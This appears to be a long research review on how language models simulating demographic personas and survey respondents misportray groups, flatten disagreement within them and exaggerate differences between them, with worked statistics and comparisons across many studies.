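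| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | no consistent effect | 27 |
| Woman | no consistent effect | 26 |

If the models were equally close to both sets of answers, only about one comparison in 40 would favour the outsiders by chance, far fewer than observed. However, the six measures all use the same texts, so 23 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. Most of the 16 identities showed no consistent effect, so models don't misportray every group.

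In one example of misportrayal, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and said it might view the issue differently because it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well think of that first, but someone who has lived with impaired vision for years is more likely to just give their opinion on immigration.

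The effect disappeared in two more constrained tasks. In one, people of different races and models simulating them judged whether messages were toxic. In the other, people of different genders and models simulating them reworded complaints positively. The persona hardly changed the models' answers in either task, so the models had little room to misportray a group. But these tasks didn't include people with impaired vision or members of Generation Z, so the result doesn't show that simulated annotators are safe for every group.

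### How much the comparison can show

A model can be closer to outsiders than to members without being far from either. Wang and colleagues often found no significant difference between what members and outsiders wrote. The clearest differences were for Black people and Black women, two groups that the models did not consistently misportray. So some of the effects in the table may be reliable but small.

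Another problem is that some participants probably used a chatbot. One researcher read some of the answers about life in America and estimated that 8 of the 100 outsiders imitating women had used one, but none of the 100 women. The estimates were 6 for outsiders imitating non-binary people and 2 for non-binary people themselves. The researchers had no reliable way to detect these answers automatically and left them in the data.

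A few imitations written by a chatbot could affect the results more than their small number suggests, because two of the six measures compare each of the model's answers with the most similar human answer. Those few imitations could be the closest match for many of the model's texts, which would make the model seem closer to outsiders. This probably can't explain a result as strong as 32 out of 48, but it is a reason to be careful with the exact counts.

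The experiment also measured flattening, in which simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. Flattening was far more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three.

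When simulating non-binary people, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One real participant instead described the situation as "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they". A designer who had read only the simulated answers might conclude that adding "they" to a form would satisfy everyone.

Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's answers more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At 1.4, compared with the default of 1, the text became nonsense, and even then only its choice of words was more varied than in human answers.

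### Names instead of labels

A persona prompt can suggest an identity without stating it. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names much more common in one group, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller. They used two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

Using names often moved the Black personas' answers closer to what members of the group had written, although not all the way, with exceptions including Black men simulated by Llama-2. Names helped less for the White personas.

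The model was asked to "speak exactly like" the person when given a name, but to speak from the group's perspective when given a group label. This difference in wording might explain part of the improvement. In a small separate test with simulated Black women, the wording made little difference for GPT-4 but a clear one for GPT-3.5, so the GPT-4 result is easier to trust.

Names also don't work for some of the groups that need them most. No surname suggests that someone is blind, and few first names suggest that someone is non-binary. Names that do suggest a group also suggest other traits, such as age or class.

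Developers who only want a wider range of objections may not need a demographic persona. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the same models open questions, such as what harm might come from an app that lets users rent other people's personalities. They compared demographic personas with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short random descriptions of a person's habits and pets. The alternatives produced at least as wide a range of answers as the demographic personas.

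Random descriptions did best for three of the four models. One of the measures favoured them unfairly, though, because the models kept repeating details from the description. A wide range of answers also isn't necessarily useful, since an objection based on someone's star sign may be new but irrelevant.

Demographic labels could also lead to stereotyped language. GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey sis" when commenting on a friend's post as a Black woman, and wrote "Hey buddy" when commenting as a White man.

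### Why a model might sound like an outsider

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the text that models learn from. A blind person who posts a recipe or complains about taxes rarely mentions being blind, so the model can't connect that text with blindness. It learns about the words "a blind person" mostly from texts that use them, and sighted people write many of those. A persona prompt that contains the label would then lead the model to imitate how people write about the group.

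If this explanation is right, names should help, because people's names often appear next to their own writing. Names did help for Black personas. The explanation also predicts the worst results for groups that outsiders discuss a lot, which fits the results for non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

The finding for White people needs a separate explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so other people write a large share of the text that mentions whiteness. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a theory that explains each group differently is hard to refute. Outsiders also write a great deal about Black people, yet Black people were not among the consistently misportrayed groups.

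The variation between types of question is harder to explain. White personas resembled outsiders' imitations in nearly every comparison about life in America but in fewer than a third of those about politics. For women and Generation Z, the effect was consistent only in politics. If the label alone caused the resemblance, it should appear for every type of question. The theory could still hold if outsiders wrote most of the text about some groups on some subjects, but nobody has shown this by counting who wrote what. The absence of the effect in toxicity labelling isn't evidence either way, because the personas barely changed those answers.

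Misportrayal may have other causes. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) cites research on risky decisions in which models matched people's expectations of others better than people's actual behaviour. It also mentions that companies train models to give answers people like, which may not be the answers people would give. That training is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data, showed the same effect.

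A later experiment offers some indirect support for the idea that the stereotypes lie in text about groups. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two kinds of request to GPT-4o mini and a Llama model. When the models answered directly as a persona, a classifier usually identified the persona's group no better than chance, except on questions about personality. When GPT-4o mini predicted how members of a group would answer, the classifier identified the group more than 90% of the time on several subjects. Real people's predictions differed much less from group to group.

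The exaggeration occurred mostly when requests made the group itself the subject. It may therefore be safer to ask a persona critic "What would make you hesitate?" than "What would blind parents object to?" For estimating percentages, however, asking about the whole group gave better results than polling personas one by one. First-person answers can also misportray a group, as the ones about immigration did.

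### Personas with more pride and less variety

Newer evidence covers more recent models and more ways of describing a person. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their values, their skills and their hopes. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with matching demographics. Each model received four different amounts of information about the person, from race alone to a profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 126 × 3 × 4 = 1,512 synthetic personas.

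The researchers looked for words that distinguished each racial group from White people, first in the models' texts and then in the real ones.

| Group | Typical words in simulated descriptions | Typical words in real descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, jazz, justice | analytical, career, tech |
| Native American | ancestor, land, wisdom | business, helping, festival |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, anime, patient |
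| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots | science, god, design |

Most groups had 20 to 30 people, so one or two participants could have put a word on the list of real descriptions. Even so, real people of every race wrote mainly about work, family and how they spend their time, while the models kept returning to race even when the prompt also gave the person's job and relationship status.

Most of this was flattering. A program that rates the tone of a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) gave the simulated Hispanic descriptions an average of 0.81 and the real ones 0.48. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), readers also found AI-written personas more positive and more stereotypical than those written by people. Flattering stereotypes are harder to notice because few reviewers will object to a persona described as resilient.

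Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured how much the descriptions within each group differed in meaning. These are the results when the model was given only the person's race. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Group | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Native American | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The published formula can't produce averages much above 1 for groups of this size, so the values may have been doubled by mistake. That wouldn't affect the comparison between groups. The lower variety among the simulated people is unsurprising, because every prompt for a given race was the same, while the real people had different ages and jobs. But when the prompts included full profiles, the overall variety of the simulated descriptions rose only slightly, from 1.621 to 1.713, compared with 1.910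 for real people.

Short prompts can't easily explain the difference between the racial groups, because the White personas came from equally short prompts and were much more varied than the others. The label "White" seems to have little effect on what the models write about a person, while "Asian" produces a standard story about immigrant parents.

The audit included no people from outside the groups, so it can't show whether these descriptions resemble what outsiders would write. It provides strong evidence of caricature and flattening, but only suggestive evidence of misportrayal.

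Stereotypes can also affect which people a model invents. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models write personas from answers to personality questionnaires. When they set psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and aggression, to its maximum, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. A developer who asks a model for a few hostile critics might therefore get a panel that links hostility with sexual minorities.

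### Ratings of groups

A model that portrays a group flatteringly in one task may rate it negatively in another. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues had 193 people and five open models rate 50 groups that combined several identities, as participants do in psychological studies of stereotypes. Compared with people, the models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

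The average distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline calculated from the human ratings alone. Khan and colleagues also checked whether the models were equally accurate for different groups, using a ratio that had to be at least four-fifths to be acceptable. All five models fell below that threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

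These models rated groups rather than speaking as members of them, so the study doesn't test personas directly. But their ratings were harsher than the human participants', which complicates the idea that models simply repeat what outsiders think. The participants may have softened their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced, or the training text may contain older and cruder views than people hold today. A model that writes warmly as a transgender woman could still rate transgender women poorly when asked.

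### What recent models have been tested on

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between members, outsiders and models with a leading model from 2026. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same problems as long as companies train them to predict ordinary online text. Their prediction did not cover models trained in other ways, such as on text labelled with its author's identity. It is reasonable, but it remains untested after three years of progress in language models. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used models from 2024 and finished its runs in May 2025.

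In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), Republican and Democratic personas received briefing material and rated statements such as "Democrats just don't know enough". GPT-5.1's personas moved in the wrong direction on statements about the opposing party, while Gemini's did so on statements about their own party. The paper concludes that GPT-5.1 relies on a stereotype of partisan hostility and Gemini on a stereotype of partisan loyalty. A correction that worked for one model could therefore make the other worse.

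*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, infer facts about users. All 12 drew more unsupported conclusions about users who fitted a stereotype (44.8% on average) than about users who defied one (37.0%). This suggests that stereotypes still influence recent models, although inferring facts about someone is different from speaking as them.

The missing test would be fairly cheap to run for a single group. A developer could ask 100 blind people to comment on a draft, ask 100 sighted people to comment on the same draft while imagining that they were blind, and then check which set of comments the persona critic's comments resemble more. The participants would have to write without a chatbot.

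### The objection to speaking for others

Some critics would object to simulated minorities even if the simulations were accurate. When an outsider speaks for a group, the audience may stop listening to the group itself. In an example from Wang and colleagues, relatives and carers of autistic people have often argued for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Similarly, designers have tested products on blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people, and the sighted people used the products differently.

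The objection is strongest when a question is about people's own lives, because a model hasn't had the experiences it describes, even when its answer is accurate. Accurate answers also don't give the group a say in the decision. As simulations get better and cheaper, consulting real people will seem more expensive by comparison.

The usual reply is that simulation can supplement people without replacing them. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that it may be justified in a pilot study, when asking people would be too expensive, or when the material would distress them. For instance, someone developing a filter for abusive messages might prefer not to show hundreds of racist insults to the people those insults target.

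Avoiding distress is a good reason not to ask people to label toxic messages, and Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal by race in that task. It is a weaker reason for not asking people about their own lives. Many of the non-binary participants gave emotional answers full of personal anecdotes, and the researchers suspect that these participants wanted to answer the questions themselves.

Whether a simulation supplements consultation with real people depends on what happens afterward. If a school revises its plans in response to simulated blind parents and then shows the revised plans to real blind parents, the real parents can still correct mistakes. But if the simulation misrepresented blind parents, the school may already have spent its accessibility budget on problems that sighted people imagine, leaving less money and time for the problems blind parents actually have.

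## Lost disagreement within groups

Blind parents disagree with one another about schools, as all parents do. Simulated members of a group usually disagree much less than real members do, and Wang and colleagues found this in nearly every group they tested. A comparison with national survey results can miss the problem, because a simulated panel can match the population as a whole even if it loses most of the disagreement within each group.

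### The right total from the wrong groups

Suppose a school district is considering uniforms. Half of its parents live in the north and half in the south. In a real survey, 40% of northern parents and 60% of southern parents support uniforms. In a simulation, 5% of northern personas and 95% of southern ones do. Overall support is 50% in both cases.

The overall spread matches too. If we count support as 1 and opposition as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), where p is the share in favour. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the real parents and the simulated ones. To see the difference, we have to split the variance into two parts:

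total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages.

| | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Within groups | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Between groups | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.45² = 0.2025 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share explained by group | 4% | 81% |

The second row shows the squared distance between each group's average and the overall 50%. Where a parent lives explains almost none of the variation in real opinions but most of the variation in simulated ones.

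The simulation omits most dissenters. Of 100 real northern parents, 40 disagree with the northern majority, but only 5 of 100 simulated ones do, and the south has the same shortage. Two real parents disagree 48% of the time if they are from the same area and 52% if they are from different areas. In the simulation, these figures are 9.5% and 90.5%, so the board would see a conflict between north and south that barely exists.

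The problem is worst in small panels. If the board asks three real northern parents, there is a 78% chance that at least one supports uniforms, compared with 14% if it asks three northern personas.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in real simulations, where profiles explained far more of the variation in two models' answers than in people's. The table scales the variation so that the total variance of the human answers is 1. The models' totals are approximate because each is one published average divided by another.

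| | Explained by the profile | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Differences between profiles are two to three times too large, while differences among people with the same profile are only a third to a fifth of their real size. For Gemini, the two errors nearly cancel in the total.

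### Accurate averages, narrow spreads

Political scientists noticed the problem early. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, play each of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. In each role, the model rated social and political groups from 0 (cold feelings) to 100 (warm feelings).

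For the 11 groups that the real survey also covered, the simulated averages were fairly close to the real ones, and the groups ranked in much the same order. But the simulated ratings varied less than real people's, especially for racial and religious groups. The averages were also less accurate within parties. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and differences of this kind were 10 to 20 points.

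Too little variation in simulated answers makes a researcher overconfident. Bisbee and colleagues imagined someone planning a survey to test whether partisan hostility, measured as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one, had grown since 2012. The gap had grown by 7.8 points in the real data, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher using the real data would plan to survey 129 people, while one using the simulated data would plan to survey 16. A survey of 16 real people would have about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

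*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-3.5's ratings for the same two surveys. Intervals that should have contained the real average about 85% of the time did so 3% of the time, because they were very narrow and centred on the wrong value.

Bisbee and colleagues also used regression to estimate how each fact about a person, such as education or party, relates to their ratings with the other facts held constant. The estimates from simulated data differed significantly from the real ones in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those cases they had the opposite sign. A researcher could conclude, for instance, that education makes people warmer towards a group even though it makes them cooler. The estimates for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party had the right sign but were often too large.

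GPT-3.5 is out of date, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models, but one finding still matters to anyone who uses a commercial model. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the last two runs. A 10-point difference between two ratings in April corresponded to an average difference of 9.3 points in June and 7.5 in July. The update apparently made the simulated public more uniform, even though the prompt was the same.

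### Which groups look most alike

Flattening doesn't affect every group equally. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They requested 500 texts about each group in each of 13 formats, such as biographies, funny stories and self-introductions. They then converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

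Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These effects are modest. Two texts about African Americans will be more similar than two texts about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations, and texts about White women were no more alike than texts about White men.

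The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice", and in both the hero defies stereotypes with his compassion and inspires others.

People have a similar bias. Psychologists have found that members of dominant groups see other groups as more uniform than their own, while members of subordinate groups often see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. So even a model that learned about a minority from its members' writing could pick up the bias that the minority is more uniform.

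The experiment had no human texts for comparison, so it can't show how varied the texts should have been. It also mostly tested writing about groups rather than answers from personas. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used newer models to compare simulated people with real ones, and also found that White personas were the most varied.

### Opinions that are too consistent

A simulated group can also lose disagreement across questions, because someone who disagrees with their group on one issue usually agrees with it on others. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the rest. Decades of research suggest that constraint is weak in most people and stronger in those who follow politics closely.

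Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. They measured constraint by the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension, such as left versus right, can account for, and by an overall measure of how strongly the answers depend on one another. The personas' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's.

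They then removed the part of each answer that a person's demographic traits predict, and measured constraint again. It fell far more for the models than for people. So demographic traits account for much of the connection between a persona's opinions, while real people's opinions are connected for other reasons too. The models also overemphasised the main dimension and missed weaker patterns. A real electorate includes people who want both higher taxes on the rich and stricter abortion laws, for example, but a simulated population whose opinions vary mainly along one dimension would include few of them.

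The preprint tested many models, so the result is unlikely to be due to one company's training methods. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same problem in newer models. The table shows their results for an online survey in which 622 Americans answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

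| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model, did worst on all four measures. The method may explain some of this, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once and could make its answers consistent, while the other two models answered each question separately. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

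### Does learning to predict text cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues blame the lost disagreement on how models learn to continue text. This training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. They argue that this rewards the most likely text and discourages a wide range of answers.

We can check this with the northern parents. Suppose the training text contains 100 of their opinions on uniforms, 60 against and 40 in favour. If the model gives "against" a probability of q, its average loss is

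L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for an even guess (q = 0.5), 0.67 for q = 0.6 and 1.23 for q = 0.95, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. It is lowest when q equals the true share, here 0.6. The same is true for any set of answers, because the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Suh and colleagues used to train models on survey percentages. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would give every dissenting answer the same share it has in the training text.

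The training loss may contribute to flattening, but not in the way Wang and colleagues suggest. It fits the model to text rather than to people, and northern parents who like uniforms may never write about them or may not mention where they live. Real models also don't reach the minimum loss. When there is little text about a group, a model has to fill the gaps with what it has learned about other people, and unusual views may get lost.

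Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers because of the further training they received after learning to continue text. Their experiments can't establish this, because all four of the models they tested had received such training.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing three base models, which have only learned to continue text, with assistants made by training those models further. Each model answered 59 of Pew's questions about the economy in its own words, as a member of the public or of one of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants. Another model assigned each response to one of the survey's answer options.

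The base models came closer to the real answers in every comparison. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants about doubled them. The assistants' responses were also 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base models'. If predicting text were the main cause of the exaggeration, the base models should have exaggerated the differences too.

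The base models still weren't good simulators. When the score ignored the order of the answer options, they beat an even guess across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Some of the variety in their answers is probably noise, which would also make groups look more alike. The largest AI companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't check whether the same contrast exists in those companies' models.

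The assistants retained information about how opinions vary. The largest one was off by an average of 43 percentage points when it simulated people, but by only 19 when it stated the percentages directly. The later training seems to change how a model simulates a person more than the information it has about the group.

### How preference training could remove dissenters

In part of that later training, people or another model judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Unlike training to predict text, this method does not reward the model for giving each answer in the right proportion.

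In the standard theory, training balances the reward r for an answer against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original probability of an answer is p, the best new probability is proportional to

p × exp(r / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the judges find a persona more convincing when it gives its group's typical answer, so that this answer's reward is higher by 2β. For northern parents, the odds against uniforms rise from 60:40 to about 92:8. For southern parents, the odds in favour rise by the same amount. Support moves from 40% and 60% to 8% and 92%, close to the invented simulation with uniforms, and the overall average is still 50%.

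This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much judges reward typical answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another possibility, that an assistant is always playing a helpful character, and a persona prompt makes that character imitate someone else. They also point out that the later training may make all answers less random. They can't tell from their comparison which stage of the training is responsible.

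Other evidence points to preferences in particular. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models on two tasks that did not ask for political opinions. In one, people had twice chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In the other, they had judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

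Because people chose colours twice, Murthy and colleagues could tell whether a population's answers varied because individuals really differed, each with a firm idea, or because everyone was equally unsure. No model matched people's variety in colour choices, and only a few models without preference training matched it in similarity judgements. Versions with preference training were mostly at least as uniform as their counterparts without it, except for Gemma when the researchers raised the randomness of its answers.

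Hu and colleagues found in SimBench that training models as assistants made their predictions worse on divisive survey questions, so the pattern extends beyond colour associations. Together, these studies make later training the best-supported cause of flattening, and preference training is the part most likely to be responsible.

### Party labels and sampling settings

Accuracy also depends on which facts the prompt includes. Bisbee and colleagues compared personas described only by demographic facts, only by political ones, or by both. Political facts alone gave about the same accuracy as both together. With only demographic facts, errors grew sharply in ratings of parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. Leaving party out would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase another.

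Deleting a label from a persona might not stop the model from relying on labels. Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact from each persona and found that the second most influential one took its place on 13 of 15 questions. Removing the top three roughly halved the variation that the persona explained, but the models then relied on a few of the remaining facts. A developer who deletes "Democrat" may find that "liberal" or "cares about equality" has much the same effect.

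Labels can't be the whole explanation, because the base models understated the differences when Grief-Albert and colleagues gave them the same groups to simulate. The prompt's wording may also contribute. Bisbee and colleagues found that polarisation was less exaggerated when the description began "I am" instead of "You are", although the ratings became less accurate overall. They note that people also exaggerate polarisation when they estimate what others think.

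A developer can also remove dissenters by accident when setting the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, a model that gives opposition a 60% chance will oppose uniforms 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, that rises to 69%, and as T approaches 0 it rises to 100%. Developers often choose a temperature of 0 to make results repeatable. At that setting, every northern persona would oppose uniforms and every southern one would support them, even if the model had exactly the right probabilities for both groups. A model that is much less certain can therefore give answers as unanimous as those of Pew's digital twins.

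### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

On a single yes-or-no question, raising the temperature can restore disagreement that a low temperature removes. A model that gives northern parents a 5% chance of supporting uniforms would give them the correct 40% at a temperature of about 7.3. Written answers turn to nonsense well below that temperature, but a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can rescale them without generating text.

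The resulting 40% would still be wrong in an important way, because every northern persona would have a 40% chance of supporting uniforms each time anyone asked. A persona asked twice would give the same answer only 52% of the time. Real people are much steadier. In the survey that Bang and colleagues used, people who answered again after ten days switched sides of the scale in only 8.1% of cases.

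Random dissent is also unrelated to the persona's other answers. A real mother who opposes uniforms because of the cost will probably object to an expensive school trip too, but a persona that opposed uniforms by chance is no more likely than the other personas to object to the trip. Extra randomness therefore gives the board more disagreement, but no dissenters it could identify and talk to.

Simulated members of a group often still disagree less than real members do. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their assistants at a temperature of 1.5, and the responses were still far too similar. Suchecki and Florès asked the same persona for answers repeatedly and found that the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in real people that profiles don't explain. Murthy and colleagues found that adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt produced more variety than personas or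 a higher temperature did, but still much less than people show.

### Giving each persona its own disagreements

Bang and colleagues take the opposite approach. They use a four-step method to write a few stable disagreements into each persona and then make its answers less random. They call these latent-predisposition personas because each one has hidden tendencies in addition to its demographic profile and party.

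First, a random draw gives each persona three kinds of tendency:

- A level of interest in politics, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
- The importance of six values, such as tradition, security and achievement. The draw ignores party, so Democrats and Republicans can share values.
- A position on each issue relative to people with similar politics. A persona might be "noticeably more conservative" than they are on taxes and "about the same" on climate.

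Personas with a high interest in politics have no such deviations. Those with a medium interest agree with people like them on 48% of issues, and those with a low interest agree on 19%. This follows the finding that people who pay little attention to politics form their opinions issue by issue.

In the second step, the model reads the persona and gives a probability to every answer. The third step sharpens these probabilities as a temperature of 0.15 would. A persona's chance of opposing a measure might rise from 60% to 94%, so it would give the same answer nearly every time. Sharpening would remove the dissenters among ordinary personas, but here the prompts already make members of the same party differ from one another.

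Finally, the method shifts the answers to match published survey results for each party. It keeps the personas in the same order on each question, so the most conservative persona on taxes is still the most conservative on that question.

The table compares this method with others using Qwen and the online survey of 622 Americans. Correlation error measures how far the simulated relationships between answers are from the real ones. Reliability is how closely a persona's answers agree when it answers twice, divided by the same figure for people. All the simulated samples were adjusted to published results.

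| | Correlation error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic and political facts | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| The same facts, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| The same facts with a life story | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| The same facts, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

Random answers weaken every correlation, so raising the temperature seems to help whenever the simulated opinions are too consistent. It lowers the correlation error but also makes the answers less reliable, as the reliability column shows. Sharpening can make ordinary personas reliable, but their opinions then follow the party line even more closely. Only the latent-predisposition personas combine moderate correlation error with human-like reliability. They switched sides between two answers in 7.4% of cases, compared with 8.1% for humans and 15%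 to 18% for the best versions of the other methods.

Bang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more surveys and with Gemma. When they held reliability at 90% of the human level, their method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations, although its lead was uncertain in one. Adding hobbies and routines instead of political tendencies gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts don't explain the gain. The deviations on each issue mattered most, and removing them raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85 for Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 for Gemma.

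The remaining errors are well above those between two samples of real people. Gemma's personas also became too unlikely to switch sides, doing so in only 0.4% of cases. The researchers couldn't sharpen GPT-6.1-Sol's probabilities because the model doesn't provide them. The method reduced that model's error from 3.91 to 2.47 when they adjusted the answers to national results, but when they used results for each party, the method's error was 2.22, compared with 1.91 for the best alternative.

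Reactions to new information also remained exaggerated. In an experiment on government spending, news-style messages had shifted real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's ordinary personas shifted by 0.64, and the latent-predisposition personas by 0.39 to 0.48. A developer who used such a panel to compare two versions of a message would still greatly overestimate the effect of the wording.

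The method has a more basic limit for persona critics, because the developer has to name each issue in advance and the adjustment needs survey results, which don't exist for a new draft. A deviation on taxes doesn't carry over to an issue the prompt leaves out. All three surveys covered American politics, where party is the main division. The deviations are random draws, so they can ensure that some northern parents favour uniforms, but the model still has to invent their reasons.

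## Simulated groups as critics of plans and model answers

Giving personas their own disagreements ensures that some of them dislike school uniforms, but someone still has to think to ask about uniforms. A critic has to find the problems in a plan without being asked about them. For example, a mother reading a plan for a longer school day has to notice that the last bus leaves before the homework club ends, decide whether this matters more to her than the better lunches in the same plan, and explain it well enough for the school to fix it. A persona critic can fail at any of these steps. It may overlook the bus problem, list it among many trivial complaints, or object to it for a reason that no parent has.

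Comparisons with surveys mostly test how a group weighs a problem that a pollster has already named. They show little about whether simulated people would notice the problem or why they would mind it. The study of federal rules by Spangher and colleagues tested reasons, but few people who build persona critics have run a similar test.

### Three systems that collect objections

Plurals, the library that Ashkinaze and colleagues used for the charter-school experiment, lets users choose whether critics work separately or read one another's comments first. It can also build personas from the American National Election Studies, which gives a panel a realistic mix of American backgrounds.

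The charter-school loop doesn't count how many simulated parents raise each objection. The model that rewrites the draft selects which objections to address, so a complaint from one simulated parent can change the text as much as a complaint from all three. The 20 real parents only compared finished descriptions, so the experiment didn't test whether they shared the simulated parents' objections.

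Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, built a pipeline to find disagreements about the risks of AI systems, such as a medical assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery. GPT-4o first names nine kinds of stakeholder, including surgeons, patients and family members. The pipeline inserts each one into the description of the system (for example, "surgeons using" the assistant) and rewords the result in six ways. For each wording, a model then picks risks from an IBM catalogue.

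A risk counts for a stakeholder only if it appears for every wording that produced any risks. If any two stakeholders differ over a risk, the pipeline records a conflict. It found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detector, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant. The pipeline also writes out each stakeholder's reasons for and against calling something a risk. These can show that two stakeholders draw opposite conclusions from the same consideration. For instance, one may think that human review of each decision removes the risk, while another thinks the risk remains.

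The number of conflicts is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the strict rule. Suppose "biased data" appears for all six wordings about surgeons and for five of the six about patients. The pipeline records a conflict, although the results differ for only one wording. If the risk appears for five of the six wordings for both groups, the pipeline records the risk for neither group. In the fraud case, one stakeholder had no risks under any wording, and Yadav and colleagues left that stakeholder out of the results, although having no objections is also an opinion. They consulted no real stakeholders and acknowledge that simulated ones may miss the complexity of real situations.

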